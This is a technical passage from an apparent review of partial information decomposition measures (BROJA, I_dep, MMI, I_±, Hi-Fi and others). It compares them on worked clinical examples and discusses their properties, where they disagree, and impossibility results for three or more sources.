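The Blackwell order determines whether a source has unique information, but not how much. Bertschinger and colleagues noticed that the order depends only on each source's separate relationship with the target. They assume that the amount of unique information also depends only on these two relationships. Redundancy must then depend on them too, because R = I(X1;Y) − U1, and only synergy depends on the full joint distribution.

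Now consider every joint distribution Q that keeps both source-target relationships as they are in the data. R, U1 and U2 are the same in all of them. Their sum cannot exceed the joint information I_Q(X1,X2;Y) in any of them, or synergy would be negative there. BROJA sets the sum equal to the smallest joint information, which means that at least one of the distributions has no synergy:

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − minQ I_Q(X1,X2;Y)

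R = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − minQ I_Q(X1,X2;Y)

U1 = minQ I_Q(X1;Y|X2)

(Griffith and Koch arrived at the same quantity independently, from a different starting point.)

To illustrate the minimisation, suppose an alarm sounds only when both the film and the note are positive, and each is positive for half the patients, independently of the other. The alarm sounds for a quarter of them, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Either source alone gives 0.311 bits, and both together give all 0.811. When the alarm is silent, the film and the note are each positive in a third of cases. Under Q, the note can therefore agree with the film for every patient without changing how either relates to the alarm. The second source adds nothing in that distribution, so the joint information falls to 0.311, its minimum. BROJA then gives R = 0.311, no unique information and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5.

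In the two-bit copy, the target determines both bits, so the data's own distribution is the only candidate for Q, and R = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that BROJA gives the least redundancy and the least synergy of any continuous measure that satisfies the same assumption without negative components. They also show that with any of the others, someone who had never observed the two sources together could in some cases still deduce that they were synergistic. Since synergy is supposed to lie in the combination, this is a good reason to prefer BROJA if we accept the assumption. The assumption would also let an auditor work out redundancy and unique information from labelled films of some patients and labelled notes of others in the same population, with paired records needed only for the synergy.

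Critics reply that BROJA introduces correlation between the sources and so overstates redundancy. In the alarm example, the film and the note are independent in the data but identical in Q. By Bertschinger and colleagues' reasoning, this is harmless because Q is only a way to find how much of the joint information the separate relationships guarantee, not a model of the patients. The objection is stronger against the assumption that the relation between the sources doesn't matter. According to Liardi and colleagues, Ince extended the decision problem to a broader game-theoretic setting and found cases in which it does.

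In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) identified another weakness: redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. In the examples above, BROJA finds 0.311 bits of redundancy about whether the alarm sounds but none about the pair of findings, even though the pair determines whether the alarm sounds. Any measure that gives zero for the pair and a positive amount for the alarm has this weakness. For a model that outputs a detailed diagnosis, redundancy about the diagnosis may therefore be smaller than redundancy about a yes-or-no summary of it. Rauh and colleagues also found that BROJA doesn't extend to a full non-negative decomposition for more than two sources.

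### Kolchinsky's measure

Kolchinsky also uses the Blackwell order, but defines redundancy directly. In set theory, the intersection of two sets is the largest set that both contain. By analogy, redundancy is the information in the most informative variable Q that is a garbling of every source:

R = max I(Q;Y), where Q is a garbling of X1 and of X2

In the alarm example, the film and the note relate to the alarm in the same way, so either can serve as Q, and R = 0.311 as with BROJA. In the two-bit copy, a garbling of the film can reflect only the fluid, and a garbling of the note only the fever. A variable that is a garbling of both sources therefore reflects neither the fluid nor the fever, so R = 0. The definition works for any number of sources. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* points out that Q also shows what the redundant information is, not only how much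 there is.

Kolchinsky's measure differs from BROJA when the findings in the copy are correlated. Suppose fluid and fever are still equally common but agree in 90% of patients. Each finding then gives 0.531 bits about the other, and BROJA reports this as redundancy. Kolchinsky's measure still gives 0, because all four combinations of findings occur, so no garbling of one finding that carries information is also a garbling of the other. If the findings agreed in every patient, the measure would give 1 bit. Kolchinsky argues that imperfectly correlated sources give information about different parts of the target, so little is available from both. This follows from the definition, but it means a few patients whose findings disagree can change the redundancy from 1 bit to 0.

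A redundancy of 0 would also make synergy negative in this example, since the joint information is 1.469 bits and 1.469 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.531. Kolchinsky responds by dropping the rule that ties synergy to redundancy. Synergy is instead the joint information minus the union information, which is the least information in any variable of which all the sources are garblings. Union information equals the minimum in BROJA's formulas, so Kolchinsky's synergy equals BROJA's and is never negative. However, the components no longer add up to the joint information. In this example, each source would have one unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy, for a total of 2 bits rather than 1.469. *Unique Information Through the Lens of Channel Ordering* remarks that information is not a conserved quantity, so perhaps nobody should expect a sum. But an auditor who used this measure could not report the components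 as shares of a whole.

The calculation can also be slow, because the number of candidates for Q may grow exponentially with the number of readings. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition*, generalised the measure to a trade-off between predicting the target well and revealing little about which source supplied the information. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for computing this trade-off.

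*Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* proposes another successor that keeps both the Blackwell order and the sum. It compares the sources on a separate yes-or-no question for each outcome, such as "A or not A?", and averages the results. The components are never negative, however many sources there are. But in the two-bit copy, the film and the note are interchangeable on every such question, so redundancy is one full bit again. Decision theory doesn't resolve the dispute with Finn and Lizier, because the amount of redundancy still depends on whether the decisions concern the whole target or one outcome at a time.

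### I_dep

James and colleagues are among the critics who think that BROJA inflates the correlation between sources. Their measure, I_dep, takes account of how the sources relate to each other. It compares a series of models, each of which keeps some of the relationships between pairs of variables and is otherwise as random as possible. The unique information of X1 is the smallest increase in the information about the target that results from adding the relationship between X1 and Y to one of these models. For two sources, this comes down to

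U1 = min{I_A(X1;Y|X2), I_B(X1;Y|X2)}

where A is the most random distribution that keeps both source-target relationships, and B is the most random one that also keeps the relationship between the sources. Redundancy is I(X1;Y) − U1.

In the two-bit copy, A and B are both the true distribution, so each source has one unique bit and redundancy is 0. In the alarm example, A gives 0.230 bits and B gives 0.5, so each source has 0.230 bits of unique information, and redundancy is 0.311 − 0.230, or about 0.08.

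I_dep never gives negative components for two sources and satisfies the identity property. In the alarm example, however, it assigns unique information to both the film and the note, even though they are equally useful in every decision about the alarm and either could replace the other. This could be defended on the grounds that they are different observations and are positive for different patients, but that difference matters only to someone who has both, and BROJA counts it as synergy for such a person. I_dep also provides a full decomposition only for two sources.

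### Pointwise measures

The measures so far average over cases at some stage before they split the information. Pointwise measures make the split within each case, starting from the information that a single reading x gives about the outcome y that actually occurred:

i(x;y) = log2[p(y|x) / p(y)]

Pointwise mutual information is negative when the reading makes the truth look less likely. In the earlier example, the film reading is right nine times in ten and half the patients have pneumonia. A correct reading gives log2(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits and a wrong one gives log2(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. The average over all readings is 0.531 bits, as before. Advocates of pointwise measures call the negative values misinformation and allow components to be negative for the same reason.

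**Common change in surprisal (I_ccs)**, by Ince, computes the co-information of each case:

c = i(x1;y) + i(x2;y) − i(x1,x2;y)

Ince's measure counts c as redundancy only if c and its three terms all have the same sign, so that the sources push the probability of the outcome in the same direction. It then averages the result over the most random distribution that keeps every pairwise relationship. In the two-bit copy, c = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 in every case, so redundancy is 0. Unlike the others, Ince interprets negative components as a sign of redundancy that comes from how the target depends on the sources rather than from correlation between the sources.

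**I_±**, by Finn and Lizier, separates the helpful and harmful parts of each reading. It builds on the view of information as the elimination of possibilities, which *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Mutual Information* traces to the engineer Ralph Hartley. A reading's information is h(x) − h(x|y), where h(x) = log2[1/p(x)] measures everything the reading rules out and h(x|y) = log2[1/p(x|y)] measures the misleading part. I_± takes the smaller value of each across the sources:

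r = min{h(x1), h(x2)} − min{h(x1|y), h(x2|y)}

In the two-bit copy this is 1 − 0 = 1 in every case.

I_± can give strange results, including negative information. Suppose a note always gives the correct diagnosis and the film reading is right nine times in ten. BROJA gives 0.531 bits of redundancy, 0.469 bits unique to the note and no synergy. I_± gives 1 bit of redundancy, −0.469 bits unique to the film and 0.469 bits of synergy. The negative component represents the film's errors, and the synergy offsets it. But the note alone determines the diagnosis, so an auditor who took the synergy literally would look for an interaction that isn't needed. Finn and Lizier reply that the helpful and misleading parts of the information should be decomposed separately, and that no component is negative within either part.

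**Shared exclusions**, by Makkeh and colleagues, counts only the possibilities that both readings rule out. It asks how much someone would learn from being told that at least one of the two readings occurred, without being told which:

r = log2[P(y | x1 or x2) / p(y)]

If the outcome in the two-bit copy is A, the film rules out C and D, and the note rules out B and D, so D is the only outcome both rule out. Removing D raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, so redundancy is log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits. This is a reasonable compromise in the dispute because both sources do exclude D.

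The measure does worse on the exclusive-or. If the film and the note both show the left side, then "the film or the note shows left" fits three equally likely combinations, and the sides match in only one. The probability of a match drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each source then gets 0.585 bits of unique information, even though neither alone gives any information about the target, and synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.415. The exclusive-or is the standard example of pure synergy, but its decomposition is unambiguous only if components can't be negative.

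I_± and shared exclusions allow negative components, but in return they let an auditor split the target into parts. The redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known, as with mutual information. Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure satisfying Williams and Beer's original axioms has this property, even for two sources. They consider negative components acceptable if information means statistical dependence, but a negative component has no meaning if it is supposed to be an amount that someone could transmit or use.

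### Starting from synergy

Rosas and colleagues instead define synergy first, using an idea from data privacy called synergistic disclosure. Synergy is the information about the target that someone could disclose from the two sources together without revealing anything about either source by itself. For the exclusive-or, synergy is the whole bit, because knowing whether the sides match reveals nothing about the side in the film or the side in the note.

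Synergistic disclosure finds one bit of synergy in the two-bit copy, because whether the two findings are the same is one bit of information about the target that reveals neither finding. BROJA finds no synergy there, because someone who collected the findings one by one would have the entire target without needing to combine them. Synergistic disclosure also uses a different and larger set of components than Williams and Beer do. The number of components grows so fast with the number of sources that Rosas and colleagues also offer a summary that merges many of them.

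### Properties of the measures

The table's entries come from Liardi and colleagues, with one correction. Their summary lists Kolchinsky's measure as depending on more than the source-target pairs, but their list of proofs contradicts this, and the measure's definition uses only those pairs. The first column applies to two sources, and the figures in brackets are the redundancy, in bits, in the two-bit copy.

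| Measure | No negative components | Independent sources share nothing in a copy | Depends only on source-target pairs | Blackwell property | Works beyond two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No (1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| MMI | Yes | No (1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harder and colleagues | Yes | Yes (0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| BROJA | Yes | Yes (0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reachable decision regions | Yes | No (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
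| Kolchinsky | No | Yes (0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I_dep | Yes | Yes (0) | No | No | No |
| I_ccs | No | Yes (0) | No | No | Yes |
| I_± | No | No (1) | No | No | Yes |
| Shared exclusions | No | No (0.415) | No | No | Yes |

No measure has all five properties. Four measures lack only one, and BROJA, reachable decision regions and Kolchinsky's measure each lack a different one. Of the properties that Liardi and colleagues examined, BROJA satisfies the most (16) and I_ccs the fewest (5). These totals are a weak basis for ranking the measures, because many of the properties imply one another, and Liardi and colleagues find that about a quarter of them account for the main differences.

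One suggestion for choosing a measure is to decide first what independent sources should contribute and whether a negative component would mean anything in the application. Continuity also matters when the probabilities are estimated from a limited sample, because I_ccs and Kolchinsky's measure can jump after a tiny change in the probabilities, while BROJA, MMI and shared exclusions cannot. BROJA's main limitation is that it handles only two sources. This doesn't affect a model with one image and one text, but it would affect hospital systems that combine films, notes and vital signs, unless the auditor merges two of the inputs into one source.

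## How far do the measures disagree on the same data?

In the earlier example, where an alarm sounds only when the film and the note are both positive, I_dep gives about 0.08 bits of redundancy and BROJA gives 0.311. Goodwell and Kumar noticed that, for two sources, the three equations set a lowest and a highest possible redundancy as long as no component is negative, which limits how far the measures can disagree. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that all decompositions without negative components lie on one line segment between these two values, and works out where the main measures fall on it.

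### The segment

Let I1 and I2 be the information that each source gives alone, I12 the information that both give together, and C = I1 + I2 − I12 the co-information. The equations give R − S = C, where R is redundancy and S is synergy. Synergy can't be negative, so if C is positive, redundancy must be at least C. If C is negative, redundancy can be as low as 0, which makes synergy −C. The lowest possible redundancy is therefore [C]⁺, the larger of C and 0.

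Now raise redundancy above this minimum by d bits. Synergy has to rise by d as well, to keep R − S the same. Each source's unique information has to fall by d, because R + U1 must still equal I1 and R + U2 must still equal I2:

R = [C]⁺ + d

S = [−C]⁺ + d

U1 = I1 − [C]⁺ − d

U2 = I2 − [C]⁺ − d

d can range from 0 to min(I1, I2) − [C]⁺, the point at which the weaker source has no unique information left. MMI is at the upper end, where redundancy equals min(I1, I2). *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* (2022) calls MMI a useful benchmark. Hi-Fi, a method for measuring feature importance, is at the lower end. Its information-theoretic version sets a source's unique information to the smaller of two amounts: the information the source gives alone and the information it adds to the other source.

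In the alarm example, I1 = I2 = 0.311 and I12 = 0.811 bits, so C = −0.189 and d can be anything from 0 to 0.311.

| | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi (d = 0) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| I_dep (d = 0.08) | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| BROJA and MMI (d = 0.31) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

An auditor could therefore report that all of the information each input gives alone is unique to it, or that none of it is.

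### What every non-negative measure agrees on

Every non-negative measure gives at least −C bits of synergy when the co-information C is negative, and at least C bits of redundancy when it is positive. The difference between the two unique components is also the same for all of these measures, because subtracting one single-source equation from the other gives U1 − U2 = I1 − I2. Since U2 cannot be negative, the stronger source has at least I1 − I2 bits of unique information.

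Suppose half the patients have pneumonia, the film is right about it 85% of the time, the note is right 75% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. Then I1 = 0.39, I2 = 0.19 and C = 0.09 bits. Under any non-negative measure, the film has between 0.20 and 0.30 bits of unique information and the note has between 0 and 0.10. An auditor can therefore say that the film contributes something the note does not, but whether the note contributes something the film does not depends on the measure. The weaker source always has this problem, because MMI always gives it zero unique information.

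The segment shrinks to a point when the upper limit on d is 0. That limit is the smallest of four quantities: I1, I2, and the information about the target that each source adds to the other. It is 0 exactly when one source gives no information about the target by itself or adds none to the other source. The identical copies, the target that equals one source, and the exclusive-or all meet this condition, so they needed no redundancy measure.

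Less tidy data can also meet the condition. If a film reading is right nine times in ten and the note is only a copy of that reading with one error in five, the film gives 0.531 bits and the note 0.173. The note adds no information beyond the film's, so every non-negative measure gives 0.173 bits of redundancy, 0.358 bits unique to the film and no synergy. If the wording of a question gives no information about the answer on its own, all the information the image gives on its own is unique to it, and anything the question adds to the image is synergy.

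Measures that allow negative components can give results off the segment. For the alarm, I_± gives about 0.56 bits of redundancy, well above the upper limit, and −0.25 bits of unique information for each source. Kolchinsky's measure can also give results off the segment, because its components don't have to add up to the joint information.

### Why the measures fall in a fixed order

BROJA's redundancy, as Liardi and colleagues write it, is the largest co-information in any distribution that keeps both source-target relationships. Van Santen and colleagues show that several other measures have the same form and differ only in what the alternative distributions must keep:

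- **Hi-Fi** keeps everything, so the only candidate is the data's own distribution.
- **I_dep** considers distributions that keep all three pairwise relationships, plus one that keeps the two source-target relationships and makes the sources independent once the target is known.
- **BROJA** considers every distribution that keeps the two source-target relationships.
- **MMI** keeps only the two numbers I1 and I2.

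(If no candidate has a positive co-information, redundancy is 0.)

Each set of candidates contains the one before it, so its maximum is at least as large. Redundancy and synergy therefore never decrease from Hi-Fi to I_dep to BROJA to MMI.

In the alarm data, the co-information is −0.189 bits, so Hi-Fi gives no redundancy. I_dep's set adds a distribution in which the film and the note agree for two thirds of patients instead of half, which raises the co-information to 0.082. BROJA's set also includes one in which they agree for every patient, which raises it to 0.311. MMI cannot exceed 0.311, because neither source gives more information than that.

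I_min and the measure from Harder and colleagues give redundancy values between those of BROJA and MMI. Both depend only on how each source relates to the target, so they assign the same redundancy to every distribution that BROJA considers. If that redundancy were below BROJA's, synergy would be negative in the distribution with the largest co-information.

The next table shows how far apart the measures are, which their order alone does not show. It gives the synergy, in bits, that Van Santen and colleagues computed with each measure for some small examples. Adding the co-information to the synergy gives the redundancy.

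| Example | Co-information | Hi-Fi | I_dep | BROJA | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Number of positive findings | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared bit plus exclusive-or bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One input blank | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two independent readings | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

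Hi-Fi and MMI use only the three mutual informations, so each gives the same result for the two separate bits as for the shared bit plus exclusive-or bit. Hi-Fi reports no redundancy or synergy, which is wrong for the shared bit plus exclusive-or bit, while MMI reports both, which is wrong for the two separate bits. I_dep and BROJA are correct in both cases, and so is a new measure that Van Santen and colleagues propose. The new measure uses only the distributions that keep all three pairwise relationships, and it differs from Hi-Fi only when redundancy in the pairwise relationships coexists with synergy that requires all three variables.

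In the "one input blank" example, a patient has one of two equally common conditions. Either the film or the note names it, with equal probability, and the other is blank. For each patient, it is obvious which input supplied the diagnosis, and Hi-Fi assigns each input half a bit of unique information. BROJA assigns neither input any, because the film and the note relate to the diagnosis in the same way. I_dep assigns a quarter of a bit to each of the four components. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), who introduced I_dep in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, admit that this quarter of a bit is hard to interpret in practice.

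In "Two independent readings", each reading is right nine times in ten and errs independently of the other. BROJA classifies the 0.21 bits that a second reading adds as synergy, while Hi-Fi and I_dep classify them as unique information. The second reading simply helps to correct errors in the first, so an auditor would be wrong to take BROJA's figure as evidence that the model needs a special combination of the two.

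### Random distributions

Van Santen and colleagues checked the order on 800 random distributions, 600 with two-valued variables and 200 with three-valued ones, and found no violations. They also measured where each measure fell along the segment, with Hi-Fi at 0% and MMI at 100%. BROJA's median position was 100% for two-valued variables and 63% for three-valued ones. I_dep's median was between 13% and 23%, depending on the type of distribution. So BROJA and I_dep often differ by most of the range that the equations allow.

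With BROJA, redundancy and synergy both exceeded 0.0001 bits in 91 to 100% of these distributions, so an auditor learns little from finding some of each. The measures that allow negative components produced at least one negative value in 26 to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of distribution.

In a separate simulation, Van Santen and colleagues generated about 600 systems in which two sources each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of a yes-or-no target. The sources don't interact on that scale, but MMI gave synergy above 1% of the joint information in 86% of the systems. In 46%, MMI gave synergy even though the co-information wasn't negative, so Hi-Fi would have given none. Overall, 68% of MMI's synergy came from its choice of d. When they added a real interaction to the log-odds, that share was still 44%.

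Software can add to the disagreement. Van Santen and colleagues compared BROJA results from an exact solver with those from dit, a widely used Python package. In the three groups of random distributions, dit's optimiser stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the right answer in 24%, 26% and 65% of cases, with errors of up to 0.21 bits. Some of its results implied a negative component, which BROJA cannot produce.

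### Why three measures coincide for Gaussian variables

Barrett proved that BROJA, I_min and MMI give identical results when the two sources and the target are single numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution. The proof also covers every other non-negative measure that depends only on how each source relates to the target.

BROJA and MMI give the same redundancy when each source and the target are Gaussian variables, because the correlation alone describes how a source relates to the target once both are standardized. Suppose the film's score has a correlation of 0.6 with the severity of a disease, and the note's score has a correlation of 0.5. Adding the right amount of random noise to the film's score lowers its correlation to 0.5, so that it relates to severity exactly as the note's score does. The weaker source is therefore always a garbling, or noisier version, of the stronger one.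 BROJA assigns no unique information to a garbling, so redundancy equals all the information the weaker source gives, as in MMI.

I_min agrees as well, because with Gaussian variables the source with the weaker correlation to the target gives no more information than the other about any value of the target. The minimum at each value is therefore the weaker source's information, and the average of these minimums is again the information that source gives about the target.

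If the scores in the example are independent of each other, the film gives 0.322 bits, the note 0.208 and the two together 0.679. BROJA, I_min and MMI all find 0.208 bits of redundancy and 0.357 of synergy. I_dep finds 0.068 bits of redundancy and 0.218 of synergy, and Hi-Fi finds no redundancy and 0.150 bits of synergy. BROJA, I_min and MMI agree because none of them takes account of how the sources relate to each other, so their agreement cannot confirm that the two scores carry the same information.

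The measures still coincide if someone rescales each variable reversibly, for example by taking logarithms, but they may differ if someone sorts the scores into categories such as mild, moderate and severe.

### Can an auditor trust rankings instead?

Measures that disagree on the amount of synergy can still agree on which cases have more of it. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, compared the synergy values that different measures gave for random distributions. Every pair among BROJA, I_ccs, I_min and I_dep had a correlation above 0.94. Their own measure, synergistic disclosure, correlated with the others at around 0.70 and tended to give lower values. I_± had correlations of around 0.50 and tended to give higher values, which Rosas and colleagues attribute to its negative redundant and unique components.

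A correlation of 0.94 is high for measures with such different definitions, but some of it comes from a term they share. Synergy on the segment is [−C]⁺ + d, and [−C]⁺ is the same for every measure. If [−C]⁺ varies much more between distributions than d does, the measures will correlate strongly regardless of their values of d. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the measures give similar amounts of synergy, since two measures would correlate perfectly even if one always gave twice as much as the other.

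How much the measures disagree also depends on the type of data. Rosas and colleagues describe their sampling for two-valued variables, and in Van Santen and colleagues' test BROJA was typically at MMI's end of the segment for such variables. I_min lies between BROJA and MMI, so it equals both whenever they coincide. Three-valued variables leave more room for these measures to differ. Rosas and colleagues also computed the other measures with dit, six years before Van Santen and colleagues reported the errors in dit's BROJA optimiser, so those errors may have affected the correlations.

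Even measures that correlate this strongly can rank two cases in opposite orders. Under BROJA, the alarm has 0.5 bits of synergy and the two separate bits have none. Under I_min, the alarm also has 0.5 bits, but the two separate bits have 1 bit.

Synergy can range from 0.19 to 0.50 bits for the alarm and from 0 to 1 bit for the two separate bits, and it is exactly 1 bit for the exclusive-or. Every non-negative measure must therefore rank the exclusive-or above the alarm, but it can rank the alarm and the two separate bits in either order. Within a single dataset, the choice of measure never affects whether redundancy exceeds synergy, which depends on the sign of the co-information, or which source has more unique information, which depends on I1 − I2.

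In *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compared measures on answers to a depression questionnaire from 154,291 people in the UK Biobank and 24,292 students in China. For each pair of symptoms, one symptom was the target, and the sources were the other symptom and a summary of the rest of the questionnaire. They used MMI for their main results and report that the pairs' ranking by share of synergy was consistent across five measures, including I_min and I_±.

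Van Santen and colleagues point out that some of this consistency was guaranteed. For example, no pair had more synergy than redundancy, and with the same sources and target no measure could have given a different result. The order by share of synergy was not guaranteed, so it is evidence that rankings can stay the same when the measure changes. Hourican and colleagues found almost no information unique to the individual symptoms, but MMI must give this result whenever the summary is the more informative source. They also suggest that MMI may underestimate synergy, but no non-negative measure can give a higher value.

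Rankings can depend on the units as well as on the measure. Hourican and colleagues also ranked the target symptoms by synergy. Expressing synergy in bits instead of as a share of the total changed the rankings substantially in both groups. By share, the top symptom was low energy in the UK Biobank and psychomotor disturbance among the students. The ranking of pairs was more stable, with a rank correlation between the two groups of 0.78 for shares and 0.76 for bits.

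## What goes wrong with three or more sources?

The measures compared so far split information between two sources, but many models have more. Hooman and colleagues' clinical system has three kinds of input, and an explanation at the level of patches and words can have hundreds of sources (226 for an image of 196 patches with 30 text tokens). Some measures, such as MMI, can handle any number of sources, but with three, a few requirements that seem harmless contradict one another.

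### The lattice of components

With a film, a note and a set of vital signs, some information may be available from the film alone and also from the note and vital signs together, but not from either of those two alone. Williams and Beer therefore label each component of the information with the smallest groups of sources that provide it, which here would be "film, or note with vital signs". A label never lists a group that contains another listed group, because anyone who can get the information from the film can also get it from the film and the note.

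Three sources allow 18 labels, including "any one of the three", "film only", "any two of the three" and "only all three together". The labels form a lattice, ordered by how easy the information is to get. One label is below another if any set of sources that provides the higher label's information also provides the lower label's.

The information that a group of sources gives about the target is the sum of all the components that the group can obtain. This sum rule provides one equation for each group, and a redundancy measure has to settle the rest. Van Santen and colleagues list how quickly the gap grows:

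| Sources | Components | Equations | Values left to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 7,548 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 | 7,828,289 |

A full decomposition over patches and words is therefore infeasible. A decomposition over three or four inputs is manageable, but even that has a logical problem.

### Three bits in a two-bit target

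Rauh and colleagues found the standard counterexample. In a hospital version, a film and a note each independently indicate one of two sides with equal probability, and a checklist records whether they match. The target consists of all three facts. Any two determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy, and the three sources together provide 2 bits of information about it.

1. Each source alone gives 1 bit, which is the fact it contains.
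2. The film and the note are independent, and together they determine the target. The target is therefore the pair (film, note) under another name. If independent sources share nothing about a copy of themselves, the film and the note have no redundancy.
3. The film and the checklist are also independent, because a match is equally likely whichever side the film shows. They determine the target too, so they have no redundancy either. The same goes for the note and the checklist.
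4. The film's bit is therefore not available from the note alone or from the checklist alone. It must belong to "film only" or to "film, or note with checklist".
5. Likewise, the note's bit belongs to "note only" or "note, or film with checklist", and the checklist's bit to "checklist only" or "checklist, or film with note".

These six components are distinct and add up to 3 bits. The total is 2 bits, so at least one other component in the lattice must be negative. In Rauh and colleagues' proof, the negative component is the information available from any two of the sources, which is −1 bit or less.

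The argument requires that no component is negative, that independent sources share no information about a target that copies them, and that renaming the target's outcomes changes no component. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, point out that the original proof used the renaming requirement without stating it, and they extend the result to any number of sources from three up. BROJA meets all three requirements, but only for two sources.

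I_min, MMI and reachable decision regions avoid negative components by letting independent sources share information in a copy. In the checklist example, MMI finds one bit that any one of the three sources gives and a second bit that any two together give. The total is correct, but MMI treats the film and the note as sharing a bit even though they are unrelated. Liardi and colleagues report Rauh's later diagnosis that the example contains one bit of redundancy that no sources share, so it belongs in no component.

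Exact exclusive-ors are rare in patient data, but hospital records do contain fields calculated from other fields. For example, any two of height, weight and body mass index determine the third, although they are not independent of each other.

### Splitting the target into parts

Matthias and colleagues' main theorem needs only two sources and makes no assumption about copies. It concerns three properties of ordinary mutual information that people might expect a decomposition to inherit:

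- **Non-negativity:** no component is below zero.
- **The chain rule for targets:** redundancy about a two-part target can be added up one part at a time, as with I_± and shared exclusions.
- **Invariance under relabelling:** the components do not depend on what the outcomes are called or on the order in which someone lists the target's parts.

Suppose the film and the note again indicate sides independently, and the target consists of the film's side and whether the two sides match. An auditor could start with the film's side. The note gives no information about it, so redundancy is 0. Once the film's side is known, the film gives no further information about whether the sides match, so redundancy is also 0 for that part, and the total is 0.

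The auditor could also start with the match. Neither source alone gives any information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once the auditor knows whether the sides match, the film and the note each reveal the film's side, so they share 1 bit and the total is 1. The chain rule and invariance under relabelling require the two totals to be equal.

Finn and Lizier had derived a contradiction from the same example, but they also assumed Harder and colleagues' identity property and took the contradiction as a sign of a problem with that property. Matthias and colleagues show that dropping the property doesn't remove the contradiction, because non-negativity and the chain rule already imply it.

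**Giving up the chain rule** is the usual choice, as in BROJA, I_min and MMI. Liardi and colleagues entered the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover and report that, of 20 proposed properties, the chain rule is the only one a two-source measure must give up if it keeps Williams and Beer's axioms. The effect depends on the output. A single yes-or-no answer has no parts to add up, but for a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions, the redundancies about the separate conditions do not add up to the redundancy about the whole output. If an auditor took the conditions one at a time, each given the ones before, the results would depend on the order.

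**Giving up non-negativity** is not enough for a measure to obey the chain rule and ignore labels. Matthias and colleagues' proof uses non-negativity only to establish two properties: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. A measure that obeys the chain rule and ignores labels must therefore violate one of these as well. I_ccs allows negative components but satisfies both properties, so it still lacks the chain rule. I_± has the chain rule, but if the film determines the target and the note is an unrelated coin flip, it gives one bit of redundancy and −1 bit unique to the note. An auditor could easily misread this as evidence that the note can replace the film. Matthias and colleagues think such results can be defended as misinformation, but they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the measure.

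A measure can also **give up invariance under relabelling**, and Matthias and colleagues construct one that does. It applies I_min to the first part of the target, then to the second part given the first, and adds the results. If the target lists the film's side before the match, each source has one unique bit. If it lists the match first, there is one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, so swapping two columns in a spreadsheet would change the audit's finding. Matthias and colleagues consider invariance the least negotiable of the three properties. According to Liardi and colleagues, Chicharro argues that what the target's parts stand for can matter, and would give up invariance under some relabellings so that independent sources share no information about a target that copies them.

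The proofs use discrete variables, so they don't rule out a measure that has all three properties but is defined only for continuous variables. This matters because closed formulas for many sources exist in the Gaussian case.

### Identical components, different totals

In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) locate the fault in the lattice itself. Their proof compares two systems, each with nine bits in a three-by-three grid. Each column is a source, and the third bit in each row is the exclusive-or of the other two. The target is the diagonal, which consists of the first source's bit from the first row, the second source's from the second and the third source's from the third.

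In both systems, each target bit is available from its own source or from the other two sources together, but not from either of those two alone. Both systems therefore have the same three labels, each holding one bit. In one system the rows are independent, so the target has 3 bits. In the other, the third target bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, so the target has 2 bits. Since the components are identical but the totals differ, no formula, additive or not, can recover the total from the components.

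Lyu and colleagues present this as independent of any axioms or redundancy measure, but it rests on assumptions. They consider only systems in which the bits within each source are independent, and in which every group of sources either determines a target bit completely or reveals nothing about it. They then set each component equal to the entropy of the target bits that carry its label. This last step matters most because it accounts for dependence between bits with the same label but leaves out dependence between bits with different labels, which is the only dependence that differs between the two systems.

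A defender of the lattice can reject that step. Any decomposition that obeys the sum rule has to give the two systems different components, because their totals differ. MMI does this by finding one bit available from any source in both systems, plus two bits available from any pair in the 3-bit system and one in the 2-bit system. A measure that allows negative components could instead keep one bit under each of the three labels and offset the excess with −1 bit elsewhere. The theorem therefore shows that a component cannot always be simply the amount of target content that certain groups can recover, which is how most people would read it, but it doesn't show that lattice decompositions are impossible to calculate.

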